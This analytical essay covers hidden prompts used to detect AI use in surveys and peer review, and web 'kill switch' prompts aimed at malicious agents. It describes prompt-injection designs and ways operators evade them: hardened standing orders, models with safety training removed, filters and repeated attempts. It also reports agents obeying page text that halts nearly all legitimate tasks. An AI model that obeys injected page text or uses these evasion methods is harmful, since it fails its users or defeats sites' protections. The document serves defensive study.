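In surveys of real people, the catch rate can only be given as a share of all participants, because nobody knows how many used a model. The only figure for a hidden instruction is second-hand. According to *Nearly half of online survey responses may come from AI, study finds*, which retells a New Scientist report, Anne-Marie Nussberger's team caught 1.6% of participants with an invisible request for the word "hazelnut". In one of the team's tests, 45% appeared to paste chatbot text into an answer box. Some of the gap may come from participants who copied only the visible question into a chatbot, so the chatbot never received the hidden instruction. Some of the pasted text may also have come from somewhere other than a chatbot.

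Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, faced the same difficulty without using hidden instructions. In the summer of 2025 they surveyed 250 people about drones and flagged respondents who repeatedly pasted in text or admitted using a model. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth about who had used a model. They had tried to establish it in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 student volunteers to use a chatbot or avoid one, but the students did not behave like paid respondents. Some submitted several paragraphs of chatbot text without shortening it, which made them easy to spot.

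Rilla and colleagues don't report how many of their 3,242 human respondents triggered the hidden items. Two studies of wider sets of detection tests included respondents known to be human, so they give some idea of how often such tests wrongly flag people, though not for hidden instructions alone. The 2026 preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 2.4% of people tested in person failed, while failure rates on seven online platforms ranged from 6% to 41%. At the in-person rate, people could account for more than a third of the failures on the platform with 6%.

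The other study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, used an automated check of the respondent's browser environment, developed by Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the check caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of 124 completed by people. The study then recruited 5,200 respondents and found 11–16% flagged on MTurk and 1% or less everywhere else. With no errors among 124 people, the check's true rate of wrongly flagging people could still be as high as about 2.4% (3 ÷ 124, a common rule of thumb for a 95% limit), so all the flags outside MTurk could be mistakes. Prolific paid for the study, and Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had declined to join it, objects that outsiders cannot verify the check because the company has not released it.

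### A random phrase in a paper

In peer review, a conference sends each paper to named reviewers who have agreed to its rules, and a reviewer who breaks them typically uploads the PDF to a chatbot by hand. Tests in this setting can show whether a model follows hidden text in a document and how well the defender can prove that it did, but not how often such text reaches an agent on the web.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the organisers hide an instruction in each paper's PDF for a model to put a certain phrase in its review. The instruction might be in white text at the end, for example. The organisers draw the phrase at random for each paper from a large set. The set that worked best consisted of 109,989 invented citations, made by combining 9,999 common surnames with 11 years. One paper's instruction might be to open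 the review with "Following Miller et al. (2019), this paper", while the next paper's would use a different name.

The random draw protects honest reviewers, whatever their writing habits. If an honest review opens with a citation from the set, the chance that it is the one drawn for its paper is only 1 in 109,989. A detector that looked for typical chatbot wording would repeatedly accuse people who happen to write that way. If the phrase may appear anywhere in the text, a review can contain several candidates, so the test flags it only if it contains the drawn phrase and no more than *k* phrases from the set. This keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an honest review at or below *k* divided by the size of the set.

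Organisers also want to limit the chance of wrongly accusing anyone at all. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews, and 300 open with some citation from the set. In the worst case, people wrote all 300. The chance of at least one false accusation is then no more than the sum of the separate chances:

300 × (1 ÷ 109,989) ≈ 0.27%

If the organisers accept a 5% chance, they can allow up to 0.05 × 109,989 ≈ 5,499 total matches. If there are only 300 matches, they can flag every review that opens with its own paper's citation. If there are more than 5,499, they would set aside the reviews or citations that produce the most matches before looking up which citation each paper carried.

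The Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment for running many tests, fails in this example. It divides the 5% equally among the 10,000 reviews, leaving a threshold of 0.0005% for each. A match has a 0.0009% chance of occurring by coincidence, which is above that threshold, so the correction would never flag anyone.

In tests on papers submitted to a 2024 conference, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted the citation in 98.6% of reviews on average when the instruction was in white text. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model rephrased them. Rao and colleagues also ran their test on over ten thousand reviews and found no false positives.

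The guarantee assumes that the draw doesn't influence honest reviewers, so it doesn't cover one who finds the hidden sentence and quotes or obeys it.

### 795 reviews at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method on every paper submitted in 2026. Its organisers describe the results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned language models, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Everyone assigned to Policy A had chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable.

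The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two for each paper and added a hidden instruction for a model to include both in its review. They flagged 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden text.

The organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of their reviews. Many ICML reviewers are authors who review in return for having their own paper considered. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the designated reviewer had broken the rule.

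The organisers put the chance of drawing any given pair of phrases below one in ten billion. The chance of wrongly flagging a review is higher, since a long review could contain many phrases from the dictionary. A review with 50 of them contains 1,225 pairs, so the chance of a coincidental match is about 1 in 12 million. Even if all of the roughly 80,000 reviews contained that many, the chance of any coincidental flag would be below 1%.

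The number of violations the method missed is unknown. Most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. But the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and the organisers concede that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste a chatbot's answer straight into the form. The violation rate among Policy A reviewers was also higher than 1%, because that figure is a share of all reviews, including those written under Policy B.

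NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, adopted a similar approach a few months later and drew the criticism reported in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review needs. He also initially rejected a paper because converting the PDF to Word made the hidden instruction visible, and he thought its authors had planted it to influence reviewers. NeurIPS has told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper.

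Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and thinks hidden prompts are a poor answer to the larger problems of peer review. If the requested phrases were also the same in every paper, the error bound would not apply, because it relies on the phrases being drawn separately for each paper. A person could easily write some of the phrases, such as "The claims of the paper". The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details.

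Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and co-wrote the method with Rao, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed overwhelming support. He is not a neutral judge, but the criticism of NeurIPS doesn't contradict him, because the ICML reviewers had accepted an explicit ban.

### Why the organisers could count their catches

The ICML organisers could check each flag because the mark was in the review itself. They write that they make no judgement about a flagged reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review. A website prompt meant to halt an agent usually leaves no such mark, and if a contact form submission contains a word that a prompt requested, this shows only that a model handled the text.

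The peer review researchers had no group of reviewers known to be honest, but the random draw limited false flags whatever people wrote. Survey researchers who cannot rely on such a draw need respondents known to be human, such as people tested in person, to measure false flags. They also need known agents to estimate how many cases they miss, though the student pilot by Xu and Malkin shows how easily planted cases can differ from real ones.

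ICML also set its rules before it checked reviews for marks. Its *LLM Policy* set out what Policy A prohibited, with exceptions for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Its *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the policy might have their own papers rejected. A marked review was therefore a violation under Policy A, but under Policy B the mark could have come from permitted polishing. Most visitors to a website have agreed to no such rules, so the site's owner could not tell from a mark alone whether a visitor had done anything wrong.

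### What a screen reader reads aloud

Many blind people use screen readers, which turn the accessibility tree into speech or braille and so can read out text that sighted visitors never see. Developers use off-screen and clipped text to give screen-reader users extra explanations.

| How the page hides the text | Screen reader | Agent that receives HTML | Agent that receives the accessibility tree |
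|---|---|---|---|
| Near-white or tiny lettering | Reads it | Receives it | Receives it |
| Position off the edge of the page | Reads it | Receives it | Usually receives it |
| Clipped to a tiny box | Usually reads it | Receives it | Usually receives it |
| An "aria-hidden" label, which removes it from the accessibility tree | Skips it | Receives it | Does not receive it |

Rilla and colleagues styled their hidden text so that people could not select or click it, but a screen reader can still read it. A blind respondent could hear an instruction to write about smoked paprika and take it for part of the survey. The invisible checkbox is worse for screen-reader users, who would have every reason to tick it because its label is a reasonable request. It was also the only hidden item that caught each of the nine agents in some runs.

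Hiding the instruction from screen readers with the "aria-hidden" attribute would spare these respondents, but the check would then miss agents that work from the accessibility tree. Explicitly addressing the instruction to bots would also help, because a person who heard it would know to ignore it. But the three instructions in the survey that did this caught no agents in any of the 360 runs.

PDFs raise the same problem, because a screen reader reads white text like any other text. Rao and colleagues also tried altered fonts, which display one sentence while the file stores another. In their example, a sighted reviewer sees a line about the conference track, while software reads an instruction to start the review with certain words. A blind reviewer could hear only the instruction and follow it, thinking that the conference wanted reviews in that form. The manual check at ICML could clear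 a reviewer who remarked on the hidden text, but one who followed it without comment would look like someone who had used a chatbot. Neither Rilla and colleagues nor the ICML organisers report a trial with screen-reader users.

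## How agent operators respond to defensive prompts

The ICML organisers suspected that their hidden phrases caught only careless reviewers. Agent operators who target websites can respond in more ways than those reviewers could, because they choose the model, the harness and the standing instructions, and can change any of these after a failure. A halt rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also report what the operator knew.

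### Four levels of knowledge

A test can assume an operator at one of four levels.

| The operator is | What the test adds to the agent | Earlier tests at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of defensive prompts | Nothing | KILLBENCH's ordinary agents, Mantis, WebCloak's main test, the summaries by Khodayari and colleagues |
| Aware that such defences exist | A general countermeasure, fixed beforehand | KILLBENCH's hardened agents, the ARTEX runs by Roh and colleagues, the survey agents of Rilla and colleagues |
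| Aware of this particular defence | Knowledge of its text or design | WebCloak with a sample of the scrambled markup, the agents that Pasquini and colleagues told to lie about their model |
| Able to try repeatedly | More attempts, with feedback from failures | WebCloak's second look at a page after a failed scrape |

The top row includes many of the most striking results, such as Mantis's 95% success rate and KILLBENCH's 98% halt rate. The live tests by Palisade Research and Monperrus don't fit in any row, because nobody can say what the visitors' operators knew.

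The levels are not a strict progression. AgentSnare's attackers had three attempts per task but could not identify the defence from those attempts alone. In practice, though, an operator can move up the levels quickly, because a site has to send its defensive prompt to every agent it wants to stop, and anyone who saves the page has a copy. Text hidden from people who view the page is still readable in its source. A test for a site that somebody particularly wants to scrape or attack should therefore assume at least the third level.

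An agent may also detect the defence for its operator. In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents recognised the planted instruction as an injection without any warning from their operators. When the researchers questioned the agents afterwards, 16 of 21 judged the machine to be a decoy or were unsure. One agent ended its report with a warning that the server was collecting fingerprints of AI agents. An operator who reads that report moves from the top row of the table to the third after a single run. Attack agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that deception becomes less effective each time a defender uses it.

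### What a standing order does to the halt rate

KILLBENCH has the best measurements of an operator at the second level. Its hardened agents have standing instructions to ignore page text that would stop them, and they are given the same 550 harmful tasks as the ordinary agents. Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of readable prompt: a plain injected order to stop, a legal notice, and a prompt from AutoGuard, a method in which one language model drafts many prompts and an algorithm selects the one that works best across different agents. Lee and Park, who also worked on KILLBENCH, introduced AutoGuard in an earlier paper, *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents* (2026).

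Each cell shows the halt rate for the ordinary agent, then for the hardened one:

| Model | Plain order | Legal notice | AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 84.73% → 6.16% | 26.38% → 4.16% | 71.27% → 31.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.38% → 13.80% | 53.82% → 12.53% | 62.75% → 12.93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.85% → 3.80% | 13.65% → 4.73% | 45.82% → 12.75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.40% → 0.39% | 3.09% → 0.55% | 22.36% → 1.25% |

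The standing instructions cut every rate in the table by more than half and changed which prompt was best. The plain order beat AutoGuard against ordinary agents running on Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.2, but AutoGuard halted five times as many runs as the plain order against the hardened Grok-4.3 agent. A site operator who tested prompts only on unaware agent operators would therefore have chosen the plain order, which works much less well once an agent's operator has prepared for it.

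Some of the remaining halts may have little to do with the defensive prompt. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge whether an agent's written reasoning named the prompt as its reason for stopping. For AutoGuard against the hardened Grok-4.3 agent, it did so in 87% of halted runs. Against the hardened GPT-5.2 agent the share was only about 20%, compared with 90% for the ordinary one:

12.93% × 0.1963 ≈ 2.5% of runs

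By this measure, AutoGuard's text explicitly stopped only about one in forty of the hardened GPT-5.2 agent's runs. That is a lower bound, because a model can react to a text without mentioning it. Lee and colleagues also did not check this judge against a human. But the same agent also halted in 5% of runs with a nearly meaningless string of characters, which they tested as a fourth kind of prompt. Some models evidently stop partway through a harmful task whatever the page contains.

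GPT-5.2 refused the task outright, before encountering any defensive prompt, more often with hardening (31% of runs) than without it (about 25%), perhaps because the instruction to ignore warnings made the request look more suspicious. Even so, the share of GPT-5.2's runs that continued to the end on AutoGuard's pages rose from 12% to 51% with hardening.

### A model with its safety training removed

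An operator can also avoid refusals by changing the model. KILLBENCH includes an agent that runs on a version of Qwen3.5-35B with its safety training removed. The agent never refused a task at the start. The legal notice halted 0.16% of its runs, the plain order halted 36.35%, and AutoGuard halted 39.47%.

These results help separate two ways a defensive prompt might work. A legal notice works only if the model is disposed to refuse unlawful tasks, and this model evidently isn't. An order can still work because the model follows instructions, including some found in web pages. Lee and Park had given the same explanation after testing AutoGuard on an altered Llama model, which refused 96%, 72% and 100% of runs on three kinds of task. KILLBENCH's much lower figure comes from a different model, a different harness and a wider range of tasks, so the two papers don't establish which of these differences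 mattered.

The 39.47% average also combines very different rates across tasks, so it is of little use to a site that wants to stop hacking agents. AutoGuard halted none of this agent's runs on tasks about bias, 2% on harassment, 8% on illegal activity and 14% on cybercrime. Its rates on the remaining kinds of task must have been far higher. The plain order did better than AutoGuard in all four categories, reaching 48% on cybercrime.

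KILLBENCH did not test hardening on the model without safety training. On the ordinary Qwen3.6 model, hardening reduced AutoGuard's halt rate by 72%. If the proportional effect were the same without safety training, AutoGuard would still halt about 11% of runs, but this is a guess from a related model.

### Protection for users also protects dishonest operators

Many operators will get a countermeasure by default, because developers build protection against injection into their agents. One example is a guard, a separate model that checks each page for injected text.

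WARD (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one such guard. At every step of a task, it receives the user's request, the page's HTML and a screenshot, and identifies whether the page contains an injection, where it is and what it is meant to achieve. WARD runs alongside the agent, so the agent does not have to wait for it. Its main training set has 177,585 examples, about half of them malicious, from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms.

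Cao and colleagues define the threat as instructions that make an agent deviate from what its user wants. Many defensive prompts fit that definition. If the user wants a rowing club's address list, for example, an agent that obeys a notice to stop is deviating from the user's wishes. One of WARD's six categories of attack, "utility degradation", covers misleading or distracting instructions that make a task less likely to succeed. A bookshop's hidden remark about a catalogue that doesn't exist fits this category.

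A polite notice might still get past a guard model. Half of WARD's examples are harmless, and the researchers added text that suits the page to many of these, so that the guard would learn not to flag every banner or message. The guard might also classify a truthful statement about the site's terms as harmless. But in KILLBENCH, the legal notice was the weakest of the three readable prompts on every ordinary agent, so the text most likely to pass a guard may also be the most likely to be ignored by the agent's model. Researchers could easily check this by running KILLBENCH's prompts through WARD, which is publicly available.

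Testers would also need to record what the harness does after the guard raises an alarm. If it ends the task, the site operator gets the result they wanted, even though the model never obeyed the prompt. If it deletes the suspicious text and continues, the defence fails.

Existing guards vary enormously. Cao and colleagues ran many of them on the same test set, which contains equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples. The false alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and detection rates in the paper:

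| Model used as guard | Injections detected | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | about 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | about 5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.7% | under 1% |
| BrowseSafe | 19.4% | 0% |

The first three are general-purpose models, while BrowseSafe is a guard built to detect injections. BrowseSafe and another guard, PromptArmor, read only text, so they miss injections that appear only in a screenshot. This probably accounts for part of BrowseSafe's low score. The test set also comes from the developers of a competing guard, who trained their own system on similar data. The general-purpose models had no such advantage, and their scores suggest that an operator could detect most obvious injections with a model already on the market.

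Site operators' defensive prompts therefore work less well whenever developers make agents safer for honest users. Developers could in principle let agents obey a page's orders to stop but not its orders to act, because stopping wrongly leaves a task unfinished, while acting wrongly may lose the user money or expose private data. But a dishonest agent operator could choose an agent that ignores orders to stop, and a hostile page could use such orders to sabotage honest users.

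### Guards fail too, and sites can adapt

The argument so far assumes that guards against prompt injection work, but their record is poor. Cao and colleagues found two weaknesses in existing guards. An attacker can inject text that persuades the guard itself to overlook the attack, or can gradually get past the guard by revising the text after each failure. A site operator might be able to use the same methods to get past a criminal's guard.

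WARD's training is meant to close both gaps. After the main training, the guard trained on another 21,000 examples, half of which contained text aimed at both the guard and the agent. It then trained against a second model that generated attacks using a record of its successes and failures and the guard's reasoning. A third model discarded attacks that were implausible or no longer malicious, and the ones that fooled the guard became new training data. Cao and colleagues report that WARD stayed robust against adaptive attacks, including in settings unlike those it had trained on. However, they designed those attackers themselves, and an outsider with more time or a different method might do better.

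Site operators have comparable tools. AutoGuard's drafting stage returns each failure to the model that writes the prompts, and Lee and Park propose adding new kinds of evasive agent to AutoGuard's training. Pasquini and colleagues have similarly automated the design of their decoys. One model designs a decoy, several agents attack it, and another model judges how well the recorded attacks distinguish the agents. The researchers then ask the attacking agents whether they suspected a decoy, and use the answers to design the next version.

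Even so, evidence that adaptive attackers defeat guards applies only partly to defensive prompts. A fraudster who hijacks one agent in a hundred may make a good profit, but a site that stops one harmful agent in a hundred has achieved almost nothing. If a guard misses 5% of injections, users therefore face a serious problem, but sites gain little.

Agent operators also learn faster than site operators, which gives them an advantage as each side responds to the other. They have the site's text, can rerun the agent against a saved copy and know whether each attempt succeeded. Site operators can test against public models and guards, but not against an agent operator's private instructions, and on a live server they usually see only that requests have stopped. Traps that don't rely on the agent following the site's instructions hold up better. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to lie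 about their model, most could still be identified by their writing style.

### Is it enough to raise the operator's costs?

Lee and Park concede that operators can find ways around AutoGuard. They argue that its main achievement is economic, because it forces operators to replace cheap mass attacks with "prohibitively expensive" ones. To support this, they tested a filter, a second language model that the operator adds to remove suspicious messages from each page before the agent receives it. Since the operator can't tell in advance which pages carry a defensive prompt, Lee and Park assume that the filter has to process every page. The filter made the agent 3.1 times slower and raised the cost per page by 32%.

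The filter also defeated the defence. The agent collected personal data in 79% of runs, and in 84% it produced divisive comments on a news article about a politician. An agent running on GPT-4o had succeeded about as often on unprotected pages. The price of each success is a better measure than the price of each page, because it includes failed runs. With GPT-4o's 83% success rate on unprotected personal data as the baseline, and an undefended run costing 1 unit:

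Without the defence: 1 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.20 units per success

With the defence and the filter: 1.32 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.67 units per success

Each success costs the operator about 40% more. Whether that deters an operator depends on how much a success earns. If a run costs 20 cents and a successful one yields a list that sells for two dollars, the cost per list rises from about 24 to 33 cents, and the business is still profitable. An operator whose spam barely paid for itself would have to stop. The delay matters even less to anyone who can run many agents at once.

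Lee and Park then let the site respond to the filter with a defence they call the Decoy Wrapper. The site surrounds valuable content, such as an email address, with text that resembles an attack, and a script in the page shows people the normal address. The filter deletes the wrapped content along with the suspicious text. This reduced successful collection of personal data from 79% to 8%. For divisive comments, however, the agent's success rate rose to 97%, because the filter had removed the whole news article and the agent wrote generic abuse about the politician instead. Lee and Park count this as a success for the defence because the comments no longer looked like informed reactions to the news, but a newspaper may disagree, since it would still have to remove them. The test also didn't let the operator respond to the new defence, so it doesn't establish what a better filter would achieve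 or cost.

A larger gap in the cost argument is that it prices an expensive countermeasure. KILLBENCH's hardened agents needed only some extra standing instructions, which cost next to nothing to run, and these cut AutoGuard's halt rate on Grok-4.3 by more than half. Repeating failed runs is another cheap option. On AutoGuard's pages, 22.89% of the ordinary Grok-4.3 agent's runs continued to the end, compared with 58.16% of the hardened agent's. If attempts were independent, the operator would need this many on average for one complete run:

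Ordinary agent: 1 ÷ 0.2289 ≈ 4.4 attempts

Hardened agent: 1 ÷ 0.5816 ≈ 1.7 attempts

The real numbers could be higher, because some tasks may halt an agent every time. KILLBENCH ran each combination only once, so it can't show how often a second attempt at the same task succeeds. A complete run also doesn't prove that the agent caused the harm.

The site operator's costs also matter. By default, AutoGuard's selection stage has 500 rounds of ten agent runs each, so choosing one prompt takes 5,000 runs, on top of the drafting. A security company could spread that expense by using the same prompt for thousands of customers, but an agent operator who found a way around it could then use that method on all of their sites.

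To measure how much a defence costs operators, researchers could give the operator's side a fixed budget and let it choose its own countermeasures, from a line of instructions to a different model. They would count completed harms per dollar with and without the defence, including the cost of the hours people spent on the workaround. Those hours should be counted separately, because an operator pays for them once and can share the result, whereas a filter costs money on every page. The measurement should also account for how many sites use the defence. If hardly any do, an operator can run the filter only where an agent has already failed, and the average cost of a large campaign barely changes.

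## What defensive prompts do to legitimate agents

Defensive prompts also reach agents that a site has no reason to stop, such as one renewing a library book or comparing kettle prices. Among the tests described so far, only KILLBENCH directly measures how much ordinary work the prompts stop these agents from doing.

### 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2

Lee and colleagues tested a GPT-5.2 agent on 250 benign tasks from SafeArena, an earlier benchmark that matches harmful web tasks with harmless ones. Without a defensive prompt, the agent completed 78.66% of the benign tasks. They then repeated the tasks with each of KILLBENCH's four prompts in the pages. The table compares the results with the share of harmful runs each prompt halted, averaged over the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent, the hardened one and one that also uses screenshots.

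| Prompt in the pages | Benign tasks completed | Halt rate on harmful runs | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.66% | | |
| Plain order to stop | 0.80% | 52.90% | 1.47 |
| Legal notice | 1.60% | 31.88% | 2.42 |
| AutoGuard | 22.00% | 49.96% | 1.13 |
| Gradient-optimised string | 48.39% | 6.12% | 4.95 |

The agent finished about two of the 250 tasks when the pages contained the plain order, and about four when they contained the legal notice. The notice seems to have stopped benign agents more reliably than harmful ones. The ordinary GPT-5.2 agent halted in 73% of the harmful runs in which it encountered the notice, while benign completions fell by 98%. This may be because every harmful request in KILLBENCH includes a cover story that gives the model a reason to continue, while the benign requests are plain. In one harmful request, a wedding planner desperate for leads asks for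 every name and phone number on a site.

The gradient-optimised string, a nearly meaningless sequence tuned on another model, rarely halted a harmful run, yet it lowered benign agents' success rate by 30 percentage points. A prompt can evidently make an agent fail a task without making it stop, perhaps because the odd text disrupts the model's planning. Lee and colleagues count these failures as losses for benign agents but not as successes against harmful ones.

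### Cost per kill and the mix of visitors

Cost per kill, the last column of the table, is the fall in benign completions divided by the halt rate. For AutoGuard:

(78.66 − 22.00) ÷ 49.96 ≈ 1.13

This is the lowest of the four figures, so AutoGuard looks like the best bargain. But a site loses 1.13 benign tasks per halted harmful run only if it receives equal numbers of benign and harmful agents. Suppose that 1,000 agents visit and 10 of them are harmful, an illustrative share:

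Harmful runs halted: 10 × 0.4996 ≈ 5

Benign tasks lost: 990 × 0.5666 ≈ 561

Benign tasks lost per harmful run halted: 561 ÷ 5 ≈ 112

If *m* is the harmful share of agent visits, the general form is:

benign tasks lost per harmful run halted = 1.13 × (1 − *m*) ÷ *m*

AutoGuard stops about 10 benign tasks for every harmful run it halts if a tenth of visiting agents are harmful, and more than 1,100 if one in a thousand is. It halts more harmful runs than benign tasks only if harmful agents make up more than 53% of agent visits. Low base rates also made detection harder on Palisade's honeypot, but a false flag there only misled the researchers, whereas one from AutoGuard prevents someone's task from being finished.

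Whether 112 lost tasks are too many depends on what the site is protecting. If a bank loses £2,000 to each successful fraud and £5 to each failed benign task, 112 failures cost £560, so the defence saves money if it prevents even one fraud. A shop that only wants to stop rivals from copying its price list would lose far more than it saved.

The formula rests on one model, one set of benign tasks and a single run of each task. It also assumes that every agent receives the prompt. Lee and colleagues ran the benign test only on GPT-5.2 because of the cost. Gemma 4 did not follow most of KILLBENCH's prompts in harmful runs, so it might lose fewer benign tasks.

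The averaged halt rate also includes the hardened agent, which AutoGuard halted only 12.93% of the time. Operators of harmful agents have more reason than honest users to prepare for defensive prompts. If they all harden their agents and honest users don't, the ratio of task loss to halt rate rises to 56.66 ÷ 12.93 ≈ 4.4, or about 434 lost tasks per halt when 1% of agents are harmful.

Some of the halted runs might have stopped even without the prompt. GPT-5.2 completed only 37.80% of harmful tasks on pages with no defensive prompt, compared with an average of 23.4% on AutoGuard's pages. By this measure, AutoGuard prevented about 14 complete harmful runs in every 100. If equal numbers of harmful and benign agents visited, it would stop 3.9 benign tasks for each harmful run it prevented. This estimate is uncertain because agents that met the nearly meaningless string finished about 60% of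 harmful tasks, more than agents that met no prompt. The runs without a prompt were probably not fully comparable with the others.

### Why the same text stops both kinds of agent

A site sends the same defensive prompt to every agent that opens the page. Whether a visit is harmful usually depends on the agent operator's request, which the site never receives. Only the agent's model receives both the request and the prompt, and a plain order to stop contains no instruction to compare them. One of KILLBENCH's prompts explicitly rules out the comparison with the line "'Benign' framing does not create authorization". It also requires the agent to reply with a single fixed line of refusal, so an honest user wouldn't learn what had gone wrong.

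Lee and colleagues built AutoGuard to lead the model to conclude for itself that its task is illegitimate, and the results suggest that this partly works. AutoGuard and the plain order each halted about half of the harmful runs, but benign agents completed 22% of their tasks with AutoGuard and almost none with the plain order. Even so, AutoGuard cut benign completions by 72%, while the ordinary agent halted in 83% of the harmful runs in which it met the text, a small difference for a prompt meant to make models judge the task.

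### Conditional wording

Lee and colleagues suggest writing prompts that stop an agent only if its objective meets some condition. For example, a tennis club could ask agents to stop if their task is to collect members' phone numbers, and to carry on if they are booking a court. A legitimate agent could still complete its task, provided its model applied the condition correctly.

The weakness is that the agent's operator controls how the model understands the task. An operator can use a made-up wedding planner as a cover story, or give each agent a harmless-looking part of the job, such as checking a single member's entry. The model must also be willing to act on the condition. KILLBENCH's agent without safety training almost never followed the legal notice, so it would probably ignore a polite condition too.

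A website can enforce some conditions without relying on the model to follow them. If the club doesn't want anyone opening more than 20 entries a day, its server can apply that limit to every visitor. A conditional prompt is useful mainly for rules about a visitor's purpose, which the server cannot detect.

### Training that counts the benign losses

AutoGuard's selection algorithm rewards candidate prompts only for halting harmful agents. Lee and colleagues propose a second term that penalises harm to benign ones. The right penalty depends on the visitors and on what the site is willing to sacrifice. Let *d* be the fall in benign completions, *h* the halt rate, and *v* the number of lost benign tasks the site would accept for one halted harmful run. The prompt is worth using if:

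*d* ÷ *h* < *v* × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

If 1% of agents are harmful and the site would accept 20 lost tasks per halt, the right-hand side is about 0.20. AutoGuard's ratio of 1.13 is nearly six times that limit.

Adding a penalty at the selection stage may not close that gap, because the algorithm can only choose among 100 prompts that an earlier stage drafted to halt agents. The drafting stage would need benign runs too. Small losses also take many runs to measure. At a completion rate near 79%, measuring the fall to within one percentage point would take about 13,000 independent runs with the prompt and as many without it. KILLBENCH's 250 tasks are enough to show that AutoGuard does great damage, but too few to show that a later prompt is harmless.

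### Prompts only on sensitive pages

A site operator could instead leave most pages alone and put the prompt where harm concentrates. Lee and colleagues mention account settings, payment steps and pages for exporting data in bulk. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful agents in the earlier example open the export page, but only 40 of the 990 benign ones do:

Harmful runs halted: 8 × 0.4996 ≈ 4

Benign tasks lost: 40 × 0.5666 ≈ 23

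The harm to legitimate agents falls from 112 benign tasks per halt to fewer than six, and the site gives up only one of its five halts. This works only if benign agents rarely need the page. Every shopping agent that completes an order must open the payment page, so a prompt there would stop honest customers just before they paid. Selective placement also doesn't protect against harm on public pages, such as copying staff addresses.

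Lee and colleagues did not test this idea. Sites can already protect sensitive pages without relying on a model to follow instructions, for example by sending a confirmation code to the customer's phone. A benign agent can continue once its user enters the code. A defensive prompt would therefore be most useful on pages where the site cannot ask for confirmation.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to refuse an agent

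All these calculations assume someone has already sorted the agents into harmful and benign. In KILLBENCH, the researchers did this when they chose the tasks. On a real site, the owner and the user may disagree about whether an agent is harmful, as Amazon and Perplexity have since late 2025.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). According to PPC Land's summary of Perplexity's court brief, the customer has to log in personally and authorise each purchase.

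Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Press Gazette, Amazon alleged that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser disguised itself as Google Chrome, that this exposed customers to cyber attacks, and that Perplexity carried on after at least five warnings. Amazon made a broader argument in September 2026, in a dispute with Meta over a similar assistant called Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that apps buying on customers' behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

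Perplexity argues that internet users have the right to choose their own AI tools, and compares its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. It also claims that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express article *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

Amazon won the first ruling in March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from its site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. She gave Amazon's refusal more weight than the customer's consent. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that the assistant entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon".

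The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on 4 August. It held that the assistant is a tool, so it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the decision is narrow. It covers "access" under the hacking laws on the facts before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

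Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Eslinger's 1 December report, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026), the latest ruling dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The August ruling relied on the browser running on the customer's own machine, with no direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. The remaining claims may depend on whether the assistant works the same way on iPhones and iPads.

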